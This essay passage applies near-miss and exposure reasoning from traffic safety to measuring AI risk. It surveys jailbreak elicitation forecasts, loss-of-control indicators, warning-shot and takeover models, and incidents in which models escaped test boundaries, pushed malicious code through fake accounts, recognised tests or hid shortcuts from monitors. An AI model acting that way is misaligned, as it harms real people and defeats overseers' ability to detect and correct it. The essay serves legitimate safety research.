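The method relies on the fact that a model's answers are partly random, so a query that the model refuses once may produce dangerous instructions on the five-hundredth attempt. The researchers call the probability of a harmful answer to a given query its elicitation probability. In traffic terms, a query with a high elicitation probability that happened to get a harmless answer is the conflict, a harmful answer is the crash, and the number of queries is the exposure. Unlike traffic engineers, who cannot replay an encounter at a junction, researchers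 can put the same query to the model thousands of times and so measure directly how often this conflict ends in a crash.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of rarity follows a straight line:

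log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. In practice this means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent and the worst in a thousand has 1 percent. −log p has then fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Two more steps of the same size give about 13 percent for the worst query in 100,000. A model that looked safe in the test would have a query that works one time in eight.

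To check such forecasts, the team generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

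The researchers also tried multiple-choice questions in which a model could seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set the model's role and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Choosing between two written options also differs considerably from what an agent would do with real tools.

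All these forecasts assume that queries after release resemble those in the test. They cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries and rely on a line fitted to ten data points. Repeated sampling was too expensive for most of the misuse experiments, so the team used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. That measure leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

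Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a cheaper way to measure the elicitation probability itself. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × h(x)

p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The technique, known as importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

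The results show that testing a single answer to each query can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful queries when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached only 64 percent, so two models that tie in an ordinary test can differ in their rare behaviour. Rewording one query about spreading xenophobia raised the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another small model, from about one in a million to 19 percent.

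Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues because the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the set used for the forecast, and both sets contained versions of the same questions, since the team had randomly split 25 paraphrases of each query between them. The method also requires access to a model's weights and another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

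### Signs of losing control

Researchers can produce and count harmful answers, but they can't do the same for loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Indicators for loss of control therefore have to rely on conditions that might lead to it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, start from theories in psychology and criminology that explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak supervision. They measure 13 aspects of a model's behaviour in 29 tests:

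- Misaligned motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy.
- Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Monitoring evasion covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

They multiply the scores for the three groups because they think loss of control requires all three at once, so high capability alone does not produce a high score. A model that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 would get 0.064, the same as one that scored 0.4 on each.

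The team compared the scores of 13 models with their behaviour in 400 simulated cases, such as an agent that kills another program to free up memory and presents this as routine. A case counted as a failure if the agent completed the harmful action and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it. The correlation between a model's score and its failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score explained about a third of the variation.

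Part of this agreement follows from the design, because the researchers built each scenario from one aspect in each group and counted evasion of a monitor in both the score and the outcome. In the traffic analogy, the behaviours in the tests are the conflicts and loss of control is the crash, but the simulated failures used to represent loss of control are closer to severe conflicts. Exposure has no real counterpart, because the score describes a model and would be the same whether the model ran ten tasks a day or ten million.

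The Institute for Security and Technology's report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method from intelligence agencies called "indications and warning". Analysts decide in advance which observable signs would precede an event such as an invasion, then watch for them. The approach assumes that people lose control of an AI in stages. The institute's *Q&A* on the report gives a sequence in which a model first withholds information, later misleads people and then acts against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time.

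The institute soon applied its list to real incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The incidents, reported in 2026 by OpenAI and Hugging Face, by Anthropic, and by the UK AI Security Institute, involved models that broke out of their set boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. The analysts found it worrying that similar behaviours appeared across the incidents, including deception and acquiring resources without authorisation.

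These incidents correspond to traffic conflicts, and loss of control again corresponds to a crash. Without a figure for exposure, a cluster of reports is hard to interpret, because models may have become more dangerous, or developers may have run more of them for longer or searched harder for incidents.

### Collecting near misses

The indicators so far come from researchers who run tests. Organisations that use AI could also record what nearly goes wrong in their daily work, as many employers do with accidents. A 2026 article on Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls on government bodies to do this. It cites a British extradition case in which the High Court found that submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service contained two legal authorities that did not exist. The prosecutors said that generative AI might have been the immediate source. The article defines a near miss as an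 error that got far enough that it could have done harm before a safeguard or somebody who happened to notice stopped it. It is useful to record whether a safeguard or luck stopped the error, because only the safeguard is likely to work again.

In such a scheme, a caught error corresponds to a traffic conflict, and the harm it would have done corresponds to a crash. Exposure is the number of times staff used AI for similar work, which error reports do not include. An office that reports twice as many near misses as another may be twice as careless, use AI twice as much, or report its errors more honestly.

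Few governments have such a system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The number with rules that cover near misses could differ, because the rating combined six items, including an official reporting channel and a legal duty to report incidents, and only one concerned near misses. Whether a reporting duty covers near misses depends on how the law defines an incident. The report's definition requires an AI system to have caused consequences such as injury, disruption of infrastructure or loss of property. A duty to report only such incidents would exclude near misses, so the report lists sharing them as a separate task for international cooperation.

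## Can AI near misses show how likely a catastrophe is?

Even if every developer and government reported its near misses with AI, researchers would need to know what share of such events end in catastrophe to convert the total into a probability of one. This share is the counterpart of the crash-to-conflict ratio, which traffic engineers estimate from past crashes. No AI catastrophe has happened, whether that means a permanent loss of control or deaths on a global scale, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the share for AI.

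### Calibration without catastrophes

In a hypothetical year with 50 serious near misses, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.5 if one in a hundred such events ends in catastrophe. If one in a million does, the expected number is 0.00005, or one catastrophe in 20,000 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, although the count of near misses is the same.

A year with 50 near misses and no catastrophe hardly helps to tell whether one near miss in a hundred leads to catastrophe or one in a million. All 50 would end harmlessly about 61 percent of the time if the ratio were one in a hundred, and almost always if it were one in a million. This record therefore favours the lower ratio by a factor of only 1.65. In general, n harmless near misses show with 95 percent confidence only that the ratio is below about 3/n, which is 6 percent for 50 near misses. Lowering that limit to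 one in a million would take about three million near misses, all of the same kind and all harmless.

Extreme value theory, which some traffic researchers use to avoid the ratio, doesn't help here either. It needs a scale with a known point at which the feared event occurs, such as TTC, where a crash occurs at zero. Jones and colleagues had such a scale for a single harmful answer, but nobody has one for loss of control.

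Researchers can test whether less severe events predict more severe ones, as long as both kinds do occur. For example, they could check whether skipped lookups predict policy violations, and whether violations predict incidents that cost somebody money. Results so far are mixed. Near misses were not associated with violations in the six agents that the IBM team tested, but Huang and colleagues' behavioural score predicted simulated failures fairly well.

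Such tests could at least give an upper limit on the expected number of catastrophes. Suppose that one near miss in 10 leads to a minor incident and one minor incident in 100 leads to a serious one. Fifty near misses a year then imply 0.05 serious incidents. If every catastrophe has to begin as a serious incident, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 0.05 a year, even though the last ratio is unknown. The limit fails if the lower ratios change as models change, and traffic ratios already vary between kinds of conflict. It also fails if a catastrophe can happen without passing through the lower levels.

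### Would a dangerous system fail first?

Near-crashes mislead engineers about crash risk when the two result from different kinds of driving. AI near misses could mislead in the same way if they result from mistakes by weak systems, while a catastrophe would result from deliberate action by a strong one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A warning shot is a failed or limited attack that alerts people to the danger. They think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make a mistake clumsy enough for people to shut it down in time. Any disaster that people survive and learn from would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. They also doubt that harm grows in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would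 not destroy a tenth of the planet. If they are right, the severity pyramid has no counterpart here, because AI could stay nearly harmless at every level of ability below the top. They still answer the question in their title with "Maybe", because weaker systems could cause alarming events.

The blogger titotal reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), named after a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready. In titotal's simplest model, a thousand AI systems secretly plan to take over the world, and each guesses how many years of preparation it needs. The right answer is ten, and the guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two, so most systems would attack at roughly the right time. But the first attack comes from the most overconfident system, typically after about 3.8 years, and it probably fails. In a second model, developers release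 better systems over five years, and the median first attack comes 7.6 years too early.

titotal calls all this speculation and discusses several ways it could fail. With only ten systems, the first attack typically comes after 7.5 years, and with three there is a fair chance that it comes on time. A system that improves itself from harmless to overwhelming within a short time might give no warning. Some systems might wait until they were nearly certain to win, though titotal doubts that all of them would.

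The model also assumes that the systems make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if developers train them on similar data by similar methods. If all thousand systems shared nine-tenths of the variance in their guesses, the first attack would come about two years too early on average, instead of six and a half. On the other hand, developers now replace AI systems often, and a system has a reason to act before it is ready if it expects its developer to change its goals soon. That makes clumsy attempts more likely. Current systems are also uneven and can be expert at one part of a plan but hopeless at another, which further raises the chance of a clumsy attempt.

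The dispute affects what people can infer from not having seen an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent probability that current systems would turn on people, and that safe systems never produce a warning shot. If dangerous systems would give a warning 90 percent of the time, the absence of one lowers the probability to about 1 percent. If they would give one only 10 percent of the time, it lowers the probability to about 9 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is closer to the second case for the systems they fear most.

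AI companies also have to assume some continuity between weak and strong systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment (goals that conflict with what the developer intended) is unlikely in newer ones. The company lists one limitation of its case as the possibility that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

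### Models that react to measurement

Conflict observers at a junction try not to be noticed, so that they don't affect how drivers behave. Avoiding such influence is harder for AI evaluators, because a model may detect that it is being tested and developers can use the results to train it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered the problem while investigating its own near miss. In July 2026 it was testing how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model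 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the drop in attacks. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

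The attack rate in tests can't show on its own how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks in 25 percent of runs when it doesn't. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, the measured attack rate is 20 percent. If a later version recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 5 percent, even though the model still attacks in 25 percent of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests.

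Recognising a test can also raise the number of near misses. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A model that attacks only because it believes nobody real is involved would look worse in tests than in use. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice for near misses that occur, but it doesn't help with those that a model avoids because it has recognised the test.

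Newer models don't always look better. In September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Training can distort an indicator even if the model never thinks about tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement in safety, even though part of the drop occurred because the model had stopped writing about what it did.

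Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Keeping an indicator out of training should keep it informative for longer, but developers who change their training whenever they see a failure will still tend to end up with models whose remaining failures are hard to see.

### Incident counts and exposure

Near misses in everyday use avoid some of the problems of testing, but the number of reports depends on more than how dangerous the systems are:

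reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share reported

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how much this matters. Automated cars suit the purpose because companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news stories. From 2019 to early 2025, the database had zero to four incidents a month involving automated cars, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant.

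The team also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", first from the database and then from the state's records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would give 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

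A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about the phase from the database. It contained no incidents for more than half of the months, although the state had at least one collision every month. A public database is unlikely to do better for software agents whose errors stay inside a company, since car crashes happen in the street and attract reporters.

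Abraham and colleagues reply that experts can learn more from the same reports than a statistical model can. By reading them, they identified when Waymo entered California and when its competitor Cruise arrived and left, and two of these dates matched important changes in the collision record. They did the reading themselves and already knew the industry, so this was not a blind test. They also acknowledge that this method identifies changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

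Another reply is to estimate exposure separately. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes separate trends for harm and for use, and tries this on conversational AI and self-harm. Abraham's team did something similar for deepfakes, using the popularity of eight software projects as a rough measure of how many people had the tools. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but when the team adjusted for exposure and media attention, the break in the trend came in March 2022. The adjustment moved the apparent start of the problem about a year earlier, so a poor measure of exposure could easily misdate it.

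Developers have better records than the public, but even they have trouble finding incidents and choosing a denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests meant to have no internet access. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

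Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The totals include many runs that had no internet access or gave the model no reason to attack anything, so neither figure is the rate at which Claude breaks into systems when it can. The relevant exposure is the number of runs in which such an attack was possible, and counting those runs takes a good deal of work.

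AISI's tests had a clearer denominator. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. If the 122 runs include the 43 runs of Mythos 5, the rate was 21 percent for Mythos 5 and about 1 percent for the other runs. But the tests were cyberattack exercises without the usual safeguards, so these rates don't apply to either company's ordinary customers.

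### Warning or reassurance?

The same near miss can support opposite conclusions, even when it is counted correctly. The AISI incident may seem alarming because a model attacked a stranger, or reassuring because nobody was harmed. The lack of harm is reassuring only if something reliable prevented it. If a monitoring system has stopped all 20 attempted attacks on record, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The record is also biased in the monitor's favour, because it leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

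Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to misread even a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, they suggest, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies might conclude that models need to be more intelligent. They also argue that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence. People who fear AI have an incentive to exaggerate weak signals, and they will lose credibility if they do so too often.

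One remedy is to decide what would count as a warning, and what should follow from it, before anyone knows whom the result will embarrass. AI companies do this to some extent by setting capability thresholds, but judging whether a model has crossed one can be difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

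METR had examined another part of the same report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

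Their doubt applies to near-miss counts as well. If a company's methods would find few incidents whether the risk is low or high, finding few is weak evidence that the risk is low. The models' limited ability is a better reason for reassurance at present, but it will stop applying as models improve, and a count of past near misses does not show when that will happen.
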